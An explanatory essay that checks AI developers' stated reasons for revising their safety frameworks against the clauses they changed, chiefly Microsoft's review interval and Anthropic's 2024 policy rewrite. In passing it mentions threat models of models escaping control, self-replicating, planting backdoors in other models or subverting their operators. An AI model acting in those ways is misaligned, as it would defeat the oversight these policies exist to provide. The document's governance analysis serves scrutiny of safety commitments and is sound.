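# AI developers' stated reasons for revising their safety policies, compared with the clauses they changed

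## What a safety framework promises, and how a revision is checked against its explanation

A safety framework is a public policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will test those models for catastrophic risks, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve much the same purpose.

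In May 2024, at an intergovernmental meeting in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Others have done less. For example, IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

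Developers revise these policies, some of them often. By September 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework and xAI had published five. Developers usually explain a new version by saying that it is clearer, is more flexible, or reflects what they have learned. Readers can check that explanation by comparing the old and new wording and asking whether the stated reason would have led them to expect the change.

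### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines a company's risk management practices and justifies how they keep risk at an acceptable level. The core of a framework is an if-then rule: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

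Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is short and has all the usual parts. It begins with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections or a halt. Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous work. A model rates "high" on weapons if, for example, it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help in making and delivering a known chemical or biological threat.

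Developers use evaluations to establish which level a model has reached. Microsoft, for example, first screens its most advanced models with general tests of reasoning and software engineering. Models at the frontier then get a deeper assessment, in which testers fine-tune and prompt the model to bring out its full capabilities. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or encrypting its weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy).

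Under Microsoft's framework, a model rated high or critical needs further review and more safeguards before release. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Under the framework's governance provisions, executive officers or their delegates approve each release, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

Each of these statements is a commitment, meaning a statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The developer can change any of them. METR lists provisions for updating the policy among the eight components the early frameworks had in common. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise its framework significantly, and that scientific advances might add requirements or "remove the need for existing requirements". Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews each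 update before adoption, and the framework does not give anyone outside the company a veto.

This freedom to amend is reasonable, because the science of testing models is young and a fixed policy would soon describe the wrong tests. But the same company writes the promise, amends it and explains the amendment. Stelling and colleagues point out that without changelogs and reasons, outside observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments.

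### How developers account for a revision

Everything a developer itself publishes about what changed and why makes up its revision account. Accounts come in four forms.

A redline is a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked. Only Anthropic publishes them, and only for some of its revisions. Redlines mark a punctuation fix and a dropped commitment the same way, and they don't include the reasons for the changes.

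An itemised changelog lists individual changes, usually in an appendix to the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 revision came with twelve numbered items and Microsoft's February 2026 revision with six. Specific items are easy to match to clauses, but a single item can describe a dozen edits with one vague noun.

Google DeepMind explained its two 2025 revisions in narrative posts, which are prose announcements that present the new version to the public. Such posts tend to give the fullest reasons, but the changed clauses can be hard to find in them, because a post follows the themes the company wants to discuss and may skip whole pages of the document.

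xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published new versions with no account at all. There is then no stated reason to test, and a reader can only compare the texts. (From January 2026 California law has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes.)

### Checking a reason against an edit

The reader first has to identify which two texts to compare, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version label. Microsoft made a harmless replacement of this kind in late February 2025, to repair broken characters in the document it had published earlier that month.

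Next, for each commitment in the old text, the reader looks for a passage in the new text that covers the same matter, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. An old commitment with no counterpart is a removal, and a new one with no counterpart is an addition.

Then the reader decides whether each edit is material. The test used here comes from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study that counts unannounced changes across many revisions. An edit is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence that follows. An invented commitment shows how these differ. Suppose a developer writes:

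> An outside laboratory will test every new model for weapons-related skills before release. We will publish the results, and we will not release a model that crosses the threshold.

The developer could weaken this promise in six separate ways:

- "Every new model" becomes "our most capable model" (scope).
- "Before release" becomes "within a month of release" (trigger).
- "An outside laboratory" becomes "a qualified team" (actor).
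- "Will test" becomes "aims to test" (strength).
- "Publish the results" becomes "share a summary with regulators" (disclosure).
- "Will not release" becomes "will release with added monitoring" (consequence).

Only one of the six changes, from "will test" to "aims to test", replaces "will" with weaker wording, so a reader who looked only for that kind of change would miss the other five.

Zhu ranks the strength of commitments on four levels. The highest includes "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice such as "we test each model", because the present tense in a policy document amounts to a standing promise. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally recommendations. If a developer promises tests "including" four named kinds, dropping one is a material change, but if the four follow "such as", they are only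 examples and the promise still stands without one of them.

A material change is a weakening if it requires less of the developer than before, and a strengthening if it requires more. Some edits do both. Zhu counts these as weakenings and flags them. Counting them this way biases any tally towards weakening, so the flagged edits are worth checking. Renumbering and reordering are not material, nor is rewording that leaves a requirement just as strong.

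For each material change, the reader looks for the passage in the revision account that covers it. The change is announced if someone who read only the account would learn its substance and direction. It is partly announced if the account names only the general area, and unannounced if nothing in the account is specific enough to lead a reader to the clause. A line such as "various edits for clarity" does not count, since it could describe any edit. Remarks that employees make in a personal capacity do not count either.

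Zhu's procedure ends there, with what a reader could learn. Testing the reason takes three further questions.

One check is whether the developer specifically mentions the changed clause when giving its reason. Developers often give one reason for a whole revision, and that reason may be true of the revision but irrelevant to a particular clause.

One way to check a stated reason is to see whether it predicts the direction of the edit. The reader imagines knowing only the old text and the stated reason, and asks whether the clause should become stricter or looser. Some reasons clearly point one way, but others fit either change equally well and so don't explain the one that was made.

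The most demanding of the three questions is whether a stricter edit would have served the stated reason equally well. If so, the reason is compatible with the weakening but does not explain why the developer chose it. A critic may always be able to imagine a stricter text, but that text counts against the edit only if it serves the reason equally well. For example, if a developer says it lacks the staff for two reviews a year, requiring two reviews would not serve that reason, so the edit passes. A developer can nearly always pass this test by stating the burden it wanted to avoid. For a strengthening, the question is whether leaving the clause unchanged would have served the reason equally well.

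A reason explains an edit fully if it passes all three questions, and partly if it passes only some. An edit is unexplained if the developer's account doesn't address it, or if the only reason given would fit any possible edit.

### The reasons that recur

Six reasons come up again and again. They differ a good deal in what they would lead a reader to expect.

| Stated reason | Edits it predicts | Edits it does not predict |
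|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Definitions, plainer wording, merged duplicates, all at the same force | A softer verb, a dropped item, a longer interval |
| Flexibility | Looser rules on method; fixed lists that become examples | Less disclosure; loss of the goal that the method served |
| Focus on severe risks | Removal of lesser harms; higher thresholds | Weaker testing or safeguards for the harms that remain |
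| Lessons learned | Changes, in either direction, to procedures the developer has used | Changes to provisions that no model has yet triggered |
| Competitors' conduct | Exceptions that apply once a rival has released something comparable | Changes to internal oversight, reporting or review |
| Alignment with law | New duties, deadlines and definitions taken from the statute | A cut to the legal minimum where the old promise exceeded it |

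Clarity is the easiest reason to test, because an edit made for clarity should leave every obligation unchanged. Microsoft's 2025 text prints the same two sentences about securing its infrastructure twice on one page, and the 2026 text prints them once. Microsoft's changelog lists "clarity" among its reasons, which fully explains that edit. It would not explain a change from "will" to "may", because that would weaken an obligation.

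Flexibility is a harder reason to test, because it nearly always predicts a looser clause, so almost any weakening is consistent with it. It is more useful here to ask whether a tighter edit would have given the developer the same flexibility. A developer that wants room to depart from a method can keep the method as the default and promise to publish its reasons whenever it departs. That wording allows as much flexibility as changing "will" to "may", and it gives outsiders something to check.

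A developer that narrows its framework to severe risks usually argues that work on lesser harms takes effort away from greater ones. If so, the saved effort should go into something like better testing for the risks that remain. If the provisions for that testing are cut too, the stated reason does not explain those cuts.

Experience can show that a test was useless or that a deadline was too short. When a developer cites "lessons learned" as the reason for a revision, readers can assess that reason only if the developer describes what happened, because the phrase alone could explain any edit.

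Competitors' conduct is an especially good reason for a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer adjust its safeguards in view of what competitors have already released. The argument is that holding back adds little safety once the danger is available elsewhere. This doesn't justify an unconditional cut to safeguards, because the argument applies only after a competitor has acted. The change should take effect only then, and should affect only the protections that the competitor has made pointless.

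Alignment with law usually explains only revisions that strengthen a policy, even though it sounds like the firmest of the six reasons because anyone can look up the law. Most legal duties of this kind set a minimum. They require a developer below the minimum to strengthen its policy, but if a developer already above it weakens its policy, the law has permitted the change without causing it.

### A worked example: Microsoft's review interval

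In 2025, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion "every six months" of how its framework might need improving, under the heading "Updates to this framework". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February 2026, makes the same promise under the same heading but changes the interval to "at least every twelve months". The rest of the sentence is identical, so the two versions are easy to match.

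Both versions use "will", so the strength of the obligation has not changed. Its trigger has changed, which reduces the guaranteed discussions from two a year to one. "At least" allows Microsoft to meet more often, but the old text did too. The edit is a material change and a small weakening.

The revision account is a changelog of six items. It describes the revision as a one-year update following three new sets of rules: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The relevant item is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". (A separate item, with its own reason, concerns how often Microsoft repeats its deeper tests of a model.) A reader can find the clause from the words "update cadence", but can't tell from "Adjusting" whether reviews became more or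 less frequent. The change is therefore partly announced. Zhu at first coded it as announced, then reclassified it for this reason.

The stated reason roughly indicates which clause changed. Whether it also predicts the direction of the change depends on what the rules require. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess their framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its adequacy or their adherence to it. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to review their frameworks "at least once per year". New York's law also requires an annual review, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

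A company that reviewed its framework every two years would have had to promise more frequent reviews, but Microsoft's six-month interval already met all three limits. So someone who knew only the old text and the stated reason would have expected the interval to stay the same.

On a more generous reading, to "align" may simply mean to put things on the same calendar. One annual review that doubles as the legal assessment is tidier than two overlapping cycles, and this may well be why Microsoft chose twelve months. But Microsoft could have matched the legal calendar equally well by keeping its six-month discussion and letting every second one double as the annual assessment. If the extra meeting was a burden, that would be a respectable reason for the change, but Microsoft did not give it.

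An assessment under the Code must also cover whether the company followed its own framework, including any failures to do so and the reasons for them. Microsoft's clause concerns a discussion of possible improvements, which is less demanding and could take place between formal assessments. If Microsoft had aimed to match the Code closely, it would probably have added the Code's provision for an early assessment when something has gone wrong, but the revised clause provides only for scheduled discussions.

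The same reason explains a change a few lines further down much better. In 2025 Microsoft promised to publish updates at the moment of adoption "where appropriate", with no deadline otherwise. The 2026 text promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days, a deadline that California law required and the old text lacked. The same sentence also weakens publication at the moment of adoption from "will" to "may", which the law did not require. The changelog item about cadence can plausibly cover both the new deadline and the longer review interval, but the law only permits the longer interval and does not require it.

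### When an unexplained edit is innocent

A gap between reason and edit is a fact about documents. Several ordinary things can produce one.

A commitment missing from a revised framework may have moved to a companion document, a separate published policy that takes over part of the framework's content. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has had a Frontier Governance Framework since May 2026. A commitment that moves from the main framework to one of these has not lapsed, but the reader still has to compare how binding it is in each document. OpenAI's companion document appeared thirteen months after the company revised its main framework in April 2025, so Zhu does not treat anything cut in that revision as having moved there.

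Microsoft's practice may also be unchanged. Neither version of its framework requires it to publish a record of its review discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff still meet every six months, or whether they ever did. Stelling and colleagues list among the limits of their own assessment that what a company has documented may not reflect what it does. This caution applies to strengthened clauses as much as to weakened ones.

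The omission may also be an accident of drafting. People who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make, but a sentence can drop out unintentionally when someone merges two sections. Zhu calls changes missing from an account "silent" without implying a motive.

A company that removes a promise from its safety framework but keeps doing what it promised can end that practice at any time without publishing a new version, and an outsider who noticed would have no clause to cite.

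## October 2024: Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's framework was in force for thirteen months. Anthropic (2023) built it on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The company classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then need stronger protections before training the model further, and additional ones before releasing it.

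Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the whole previous text on October 15, 2024. The ASLs, which had also served as labels for models, now refer only to sets of safeguards. Each dangerous ability has its own capability threshold, and each threshold has its own required safeguards. Few of the old clauses survive word for word, so the two versions have to be compared subject by subject. Anthropic published no redline with this revision (its redlines start with version 2.2, according to Zhu). It explained the changes in an announcement post and an eleven-item changelog at the back of the policy.

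### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic describes the revision as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" to managing risk. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also cites lessons from a year of use. A review had found that staff finished one set of evaluations three days late. The old policy had left it unclear where to record changes to its placeholder tests. Some evaluations also lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

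In the policy's introduction, Anthropic adds that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Proportional means the strictest safeguards go to the riskiest models. Iterative means the company keeps measuring its models and adjusting, because it can't foresee what far more capable models will need. Exportable means other companies could adopt the approach and regulators could learn from it.

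Proportionality is a good reason to tie safeguards to particular abilities, but not to weaken the safeguards for any one of them. If the policy is meant for other companies to adopt, its rules should, if anything, be more precise. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who compares AI companies' safety commitments, criticised the new policy in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He applied what he calls the LeCun test, named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a sceptic about catastrophic risk. The test asks whether the policy would still be sufficient if other labs adopted it, and Stein-Perlman thought the looser text would fail. Parts of the policy would also be hard for other labs to adopt, since one threshold depends on the work of an entry-level "Researcher at Anthropic".

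### How often Anthropic tests its models

In 2023 Anthropic promised to test for next-level abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including during training, and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold trigger but extends the three-month interval to six months. In the changelog, Anthropic gives both intervals and says the three-month schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

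This weakening has the best explanation of any in the revision. The reason is specific to this clause and would lead one to expect a longer interval. A stricter edit, such as a few weeks' grace, would have covered the three-day delay but would not have given the teams more time between rounds. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now, but expected to be less comfortable with it once models came closer to being dangerous.

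The changelog omits two further changes to the same clause. Anthropic replaced the promise to test in the middle of training with a plan, in a footnote, to track effective compute during pretraining. Six months is also not a firm limit. Anthropic will "routinely" run a preliminary check and begin a full assessment if the check shows that either trigger has passed. That assessment should "ideally" finish within about a month.

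Stein-Perlman pointed out that with routine checks every two months, one could fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the revision, saw no problem because he read the policy as already requiring a full assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought Anthropic surely meant to start the assessment by the six-month mark, which is a reasonable but different promise. The employee may have described the company's practice correctly, but the policy's wording does not commit the company to it.

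### Fixed numbers and fixed tests

Under version 1.0, Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at about one sixth of the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. A model that just missed the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test, so Anthropic would catch it at two thirds of the dangerous level. Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold interval but drops the sixfold safety buffer. Testers instead informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, may allow a smaller increase in effective compute between tests if a model is only just below a threshold.

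The changelog mentions the buffer and says the science of evaluations is too immature to determine how large it should be. That is a fair reason to drop the sixfold figure but a weaker one for having no rule about buffers at all, because Anthropic could have required each report to state and justify the buffer it used.

The old text also counted any ability a model could gain through extra work for less than 1% of its training cost. The new standard is what realistic attackers could achieve, which might be stricter or looser. On this point, the year's experience supported stricter rules, because testers had failed to use standard techniques. Anthropic did promise, as a minimum, basic fine-tuning to make models follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Elsewhere in its account of the year, it maintained that the risk of substantial under-elicitation (testing that misses much of what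 a model can do) was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this. The Anthropic employee then conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result.

The largest change to testing is in how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under version 1.0, if a model passed a specified evaluation, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it had to write a new one and update the policy, with board approval, before resuming training. Under version 2.0, staff write a Capability Report arguing that the model is sufficiently far below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" and share it with the board before going ahead. If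 the argument fails, Anthropic must treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

The changelog announces this change and gives two reasons for it: predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The first reason would equally support a stricter revision, since Anthropic could have kept fixed tests as tripwires and also required the written argument. The second explains why the board no longer approves tests in advance, but not why Anthropic also removed the public update.

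One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong copy of the announcement, objected that red lines now depended on two executives' personal judgment. Someone pointed out in reply that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation either, and the critic withdrew that part of the complaint. The critic still held that the old conditions had at least aimed to be objective, and suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along and had now written the practice down.

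### Replication, AI research and cyberattacks

Version 1.0 contained one numerical threshold. A model reached ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. It passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries. The five sample tasks included writing a worm that spreads to poorly protected machines and planting a backdoor in another language model. Anthropic meant the tasks to detect early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to spread and survive without human help.

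Version 2.0 turns this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reaches it no longer triggers ASL-3 safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic will test the model further, and it "aims" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close, by the time a model reaches the checkpoint. Anthropic discloses the change in the changelog, explaining that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat and that it now believes abilities at this level would not require ASL-3.

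Anthropic announced this edit and gave a reason that explains its direction. But the reason is a change of opinion, and Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't include the evidence behind it. A year of running the policy can't explain the change, because the company's own evaluations had put its models well short of the threshold. The old text gives the new opinion some support, since even in 2023 Anthropic thought that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to be able to persist in the real world and worried more about someone stealing one.

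Anthropic replaced the old trigger with a threshold for AI research. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic quantified this acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that in those years computing power for the largest models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35. Two years of progress would therefore be 35 squared, or roughly 1,000. Stein-Perlman noted that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the other two sources would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast, not twice as fast, to reach that total.

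The AI research threshold is new. The 2023 policy mentioned AI research only in a speculative sketch of ASL-4. A model that crosses the new threshold needs at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expects to require more, including a strong case that the model isn't pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic's stated reason, that rapid AI progress could outrun its ability to assess new risks, explains well why it added this threshold but not why it demoted replication, since it could have kept both.

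Version 2.0 also narrowed the policy's scope by leaving cyberattacks out of its misuse thresholds, a change Anthropic did not mention in the announcement or changelog. The old ASL-3 definition covered any serious increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and testers had to try to misuse an ASL-3 model for cyberattacks as well as weapons before its release. The only misuse threshold in version 2.0 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber abilities are under "ongoing assessment", with testing either before or after release. Anthropic's stated reason, given in the policy itself, is that the right threshold isn't yet clear and similar abilities may help defenders.

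### What ASL-3 requires

Anthropic says in the changelog that its new ASL-3 requirements are "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it can adapt its safeguards as it learns more.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to misuse the model in testing | World-class experts, probably working dozens of hours per topic, fail to get information that significantly enables a catastrophe | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools" |
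| Records of use | Kept for at least 30 days | Kept as "necessary" |
| Newly found weaknesses | Fixed promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophic harm could occur | Fixed promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in attackers' abilities |
| Other AI companies | Anthropic shares test results and threats with them, within legal and security limits | No counterpart |
| Theft by states | Impossible "without significant expense" | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope |

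Flexibility is an adequate reason for the changes in the second and third rows. Thirty days is a guess at how long an investigator would need, and a company may later find a better one. In the first row, however, the outcome has changed as well as the method. "Significantly" has become "greatly", and the comparison with "other available tools" is new. Those tools could include a rival's chatbot, so a model that added little to what the chatbot already offered might pass.

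The promise to share findings with other companies served everyone outside Anthropic and was not a method of protecting Claude, so dropping it gave Anthropic no more room to adapt its own safeguards. The changelog's general statement that requirements are less detailed would not lead readers to expect the promise's removal.

Anthropic says the change in the last row "clarified" which attackers are in and out of scope. This is partly accurate, since the new text names hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and employees as attackers it must defend against, along with states that use broad, untargeted methods. But replacing a promise to make theft expensive for states with one that excludes states making a serious attempt changes the commitment itself. The same changelog item properly explains another cut. Anthropic stopped promising to guard against distillation attacks at ASL-2, in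 which someone copies a model by collecting its answers, because it said models at that level have little dangerous ability to copy.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the revision a step backwards, largely because of such changes. It complained that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with general aims and was asking the public to trust it with the details. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience, and feared that the room for judgment would favour faster scaling as competition grew.

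A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post accepted only part of the charge. The commenter agreed that the AI research threshold was much higher than the earlier replication threshold, and that the deployment rules were somewhat weaker, but thought the weapons threshold was about the same, except perhaps for moderately skilled attackers, and saw no weakening in security. The commenter also agreed that the new text was vaguer, but doubted that the old text had been precise. The 50% figure, SaferAI's main example, was based on tasks that Anthropic had called placeholders.

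Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the 50% threshold as a mere warning line in a report on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. An Anthropic employee disagreed, another commenter checked the old wording and largely sided with the employee, and Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation. A careful reader had misread the most exact clause in the old policy, which suggests that SaferAI overrated what Anthropic had given up.

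### From containment to security

Version 1.0 used "containment" for the protections that Anthropic needed before training a model. The term covered both theft and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". The equivalent term in version 2.0 is "security", which Anthropic defines as protection against malicious people. Stein-Perlman noticed the difference, which is not in the changelog.

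The change of name has little effect at ASL-3, as he acknowledged, because Anthropic had already assumed in the old policy that an ASL-3 model could not overcome simple security measures. But Anthropic dropped a specific promise to monitor its staff's own use of ASL-3 models for signs that a model was making "unexpected attempts" to act in the real world. The new text calls for access controls and monitoring in general terms, which the changelog explains by how far the company trusts the user. Anthropic mentions models that subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk to which it expects to adapt the framework. None of the stated reasons explains that shift. An approach that adjusts safeguards as abilities grow would normally continue to address a risk as models come closer to posing it.

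### The promise to define the next level first

Both versions use the word "iterative", but with different meanings. In the 2023 version, it referred to Anthropic's promise to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and continue in the same way for later levels. The ASL-4 definition had to include tests for warning signs and be ready before Anthropic trained a model past the ASL-3 trigger. In the 2024 version, "iterative" means that the company will keep measuring and adjusting, with no deadline.

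Version 2.0 still implied a deadline for writing the ASL-4 thresholds, but moved it from training to deployment. Anthropic promised to add these "forthcoming" thresholds and to assess any model above the ASL-3 thresholds against them before deploying it, which required writing them first. Before then, a footnote makes ASL-3 security alone sufficient for training to continue. Version 2.0 also dropped the promise of ready-made warning-sign tests and the rule for ASL-5 and beyond.

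No item in the October 2024 changelog covers this change. One possible reason for it is that it is hard to write tests for models nobody has built. Anthropic knew that in 2023 but made the promise anyway, so that rules would always be in place before the next model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, reported that the company still had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later told the outlet that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. The policy did define the thresholds, but not the detailed warning-sign tests. One reader replied that Anthropic had recorded the change in the changelog of a later version, but the October 2024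 text had already loosened the deadline by then.

### Whether the promise to pause survived

The best-known sentence of version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pausing scaling, or delaying new releases, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement on the British government's proposals, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". Version 2.0 omits the sentence, and the changelog does not list its removal.

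A reader could conclude that Anthropic had dropped the promise. The old sentence applied to every level, including undefined ones, while the new section on restricting deployment and scaling deals only with ASL-3. It also offers an alternative to stopping. If Anthropic can't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve quicker or simpler interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.

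On the other reading, Anthropic only reorganised the promise. The 2023 sentence was a conclusion drawn from the rest of the policy, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement that year that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in such a case. Version 2.0 makes the requirement explicit. If a new model in training becomes as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, Anthropic "will pause training" until that security is in place. Anthropic wrote in the 2024 post, and repeated in the changelog, that it maintained its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also treats the policy before its third version as containing a commitment to pause.

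The second reading fits the text better. "We will pause training" is as strong as anything in version 1.0, and it applied to the only level that Anthropic was then likely to reach. The interim measures don't cancel it, because they apply to releasing and storing a model that already exists, and the clause on training has no such exception. Anthropic kept the promise to pause until February 2026, but the 2024 revision made it less general. Readers can no longer infer from it what would happen at ASL-4, and a pause can now end once the looser safeguards described above are in place.

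The new interim measures are stricter than the old rules in some ways and looser in others. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that it had underestimated a released model, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and, in an emergency, add the "minimum additional safeguards" needed to serve it responsibly. Interim measures must meet a higher standard, "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3. If Anthropic can't meet that standard, it will withdraw the model or, where the failure is in security, delete the weights, which it had previously promised only to consider. But new customers can now keep signing up, and the interim measures have no time limit. A commenter under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* observed that Anthropic could run a model on interim measures more or less indefinitely, and that the policy no longer required a post-mortem and a change of policy.

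Anthropic also weakened its commitment to prepare financially for a pause, which is harder to defend. In 2023 it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In 2024 it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and to prepare procedures for them. A company that has warned its staff about a pause but hasn't budgeted for one may be unable to afford it. None of Anthropic's stated reasons explains this edit, since money in reserve would, if anything, have given the company more flexibility.

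### A footnote about competitors

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. In judging availability, Anthropic would not count the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A separate exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would argue its case in public as far as possible.

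A footnote in version 2.0 replaces both provisions with a marginal-risk clause. Under this clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this poses a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. The company would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own part, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

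The new clause no longer requires that the other party be a rogue state, that the catastrophe be imminent, or that Anthropic consult a government first. It also permits what the old footnote ruled out. The clause is a little too broad even by its own logic, because a rival that is only "on track" to pass a threshold has not yet added any danger.

Neither the post nor the changelog mentions the footnote, and the stated reasons of flexibility, lessons learned and proportionality do not explain it. Stein-Perlman printed the old and new texts one after the other. He thought the idea behind the footnote was fine, but he wanted Anthropic to distinguish a company that stays behind the frontier from one that races ahead because it trusts itself more than its rivals. He argued that the second company might knowingly add a lot of risk in the hope of reducing the total, so it could not defend itself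 by saying that its contribution was small. He also wanted a much louder warning than the one promised in the footnote, perhaps with an estimate of expected deaths.

In 2026 an Anthropic employee wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views, that the policy had "always had language" allowing for changes if other developers did not keep similar commitments. That is a generous description of the 2023 text, which allowed such changes only in an extreme emergency and elsewhere ruled out competitors' models as an excuse.

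In version 2.0, Anthropic also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, but the changelog in the same document covers only "the most notable changes". Under that promise, the footnote should have had an entry.

### Who decides, and who checks

In the last changelog item, Anthropic reports "a number of changes" to the eight procedural commitments of version 1.0, and every example it gives is an addition. The dropped clauses on finances and emergencies were both among those commitments, so on a generous reading Anthropic partly announced their removal. The same applies to a smaller cut in the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting duties. The officer used to report every quarter on how the policy was working, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The officer now updates the board "regularly"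 on noncompliance. That clause does not mention the Trust, although the Trust does receive the reports behind each deployment decision.

The new policy gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations immediately, whereas the old one had promised it only as part of reaching ASL-3. Anthropic would also seek outside experts' views on its assessments and publish summaries of its reports when it deployed a model. These substantial additions follow naturally from the lesson about tracking compliance.

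The changelog omits some of the best additions. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Listing these promises would have made Anthropic look better, so at least some of the changelog's omissions probably come from haste or from summarising too much, rather than from a wish to hide bad news.

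However, the outside review covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that the chief executive had received a report, but would not judge whether its conclusion was right. Stein-Perlman saw this as the main gap. He accepted that nobody could specify every safeguard in advance, but thought that vaguer rules made the decision process more important, and he described that process as little more than "CEO and RSO decide". He wanted strong third-party auditing.

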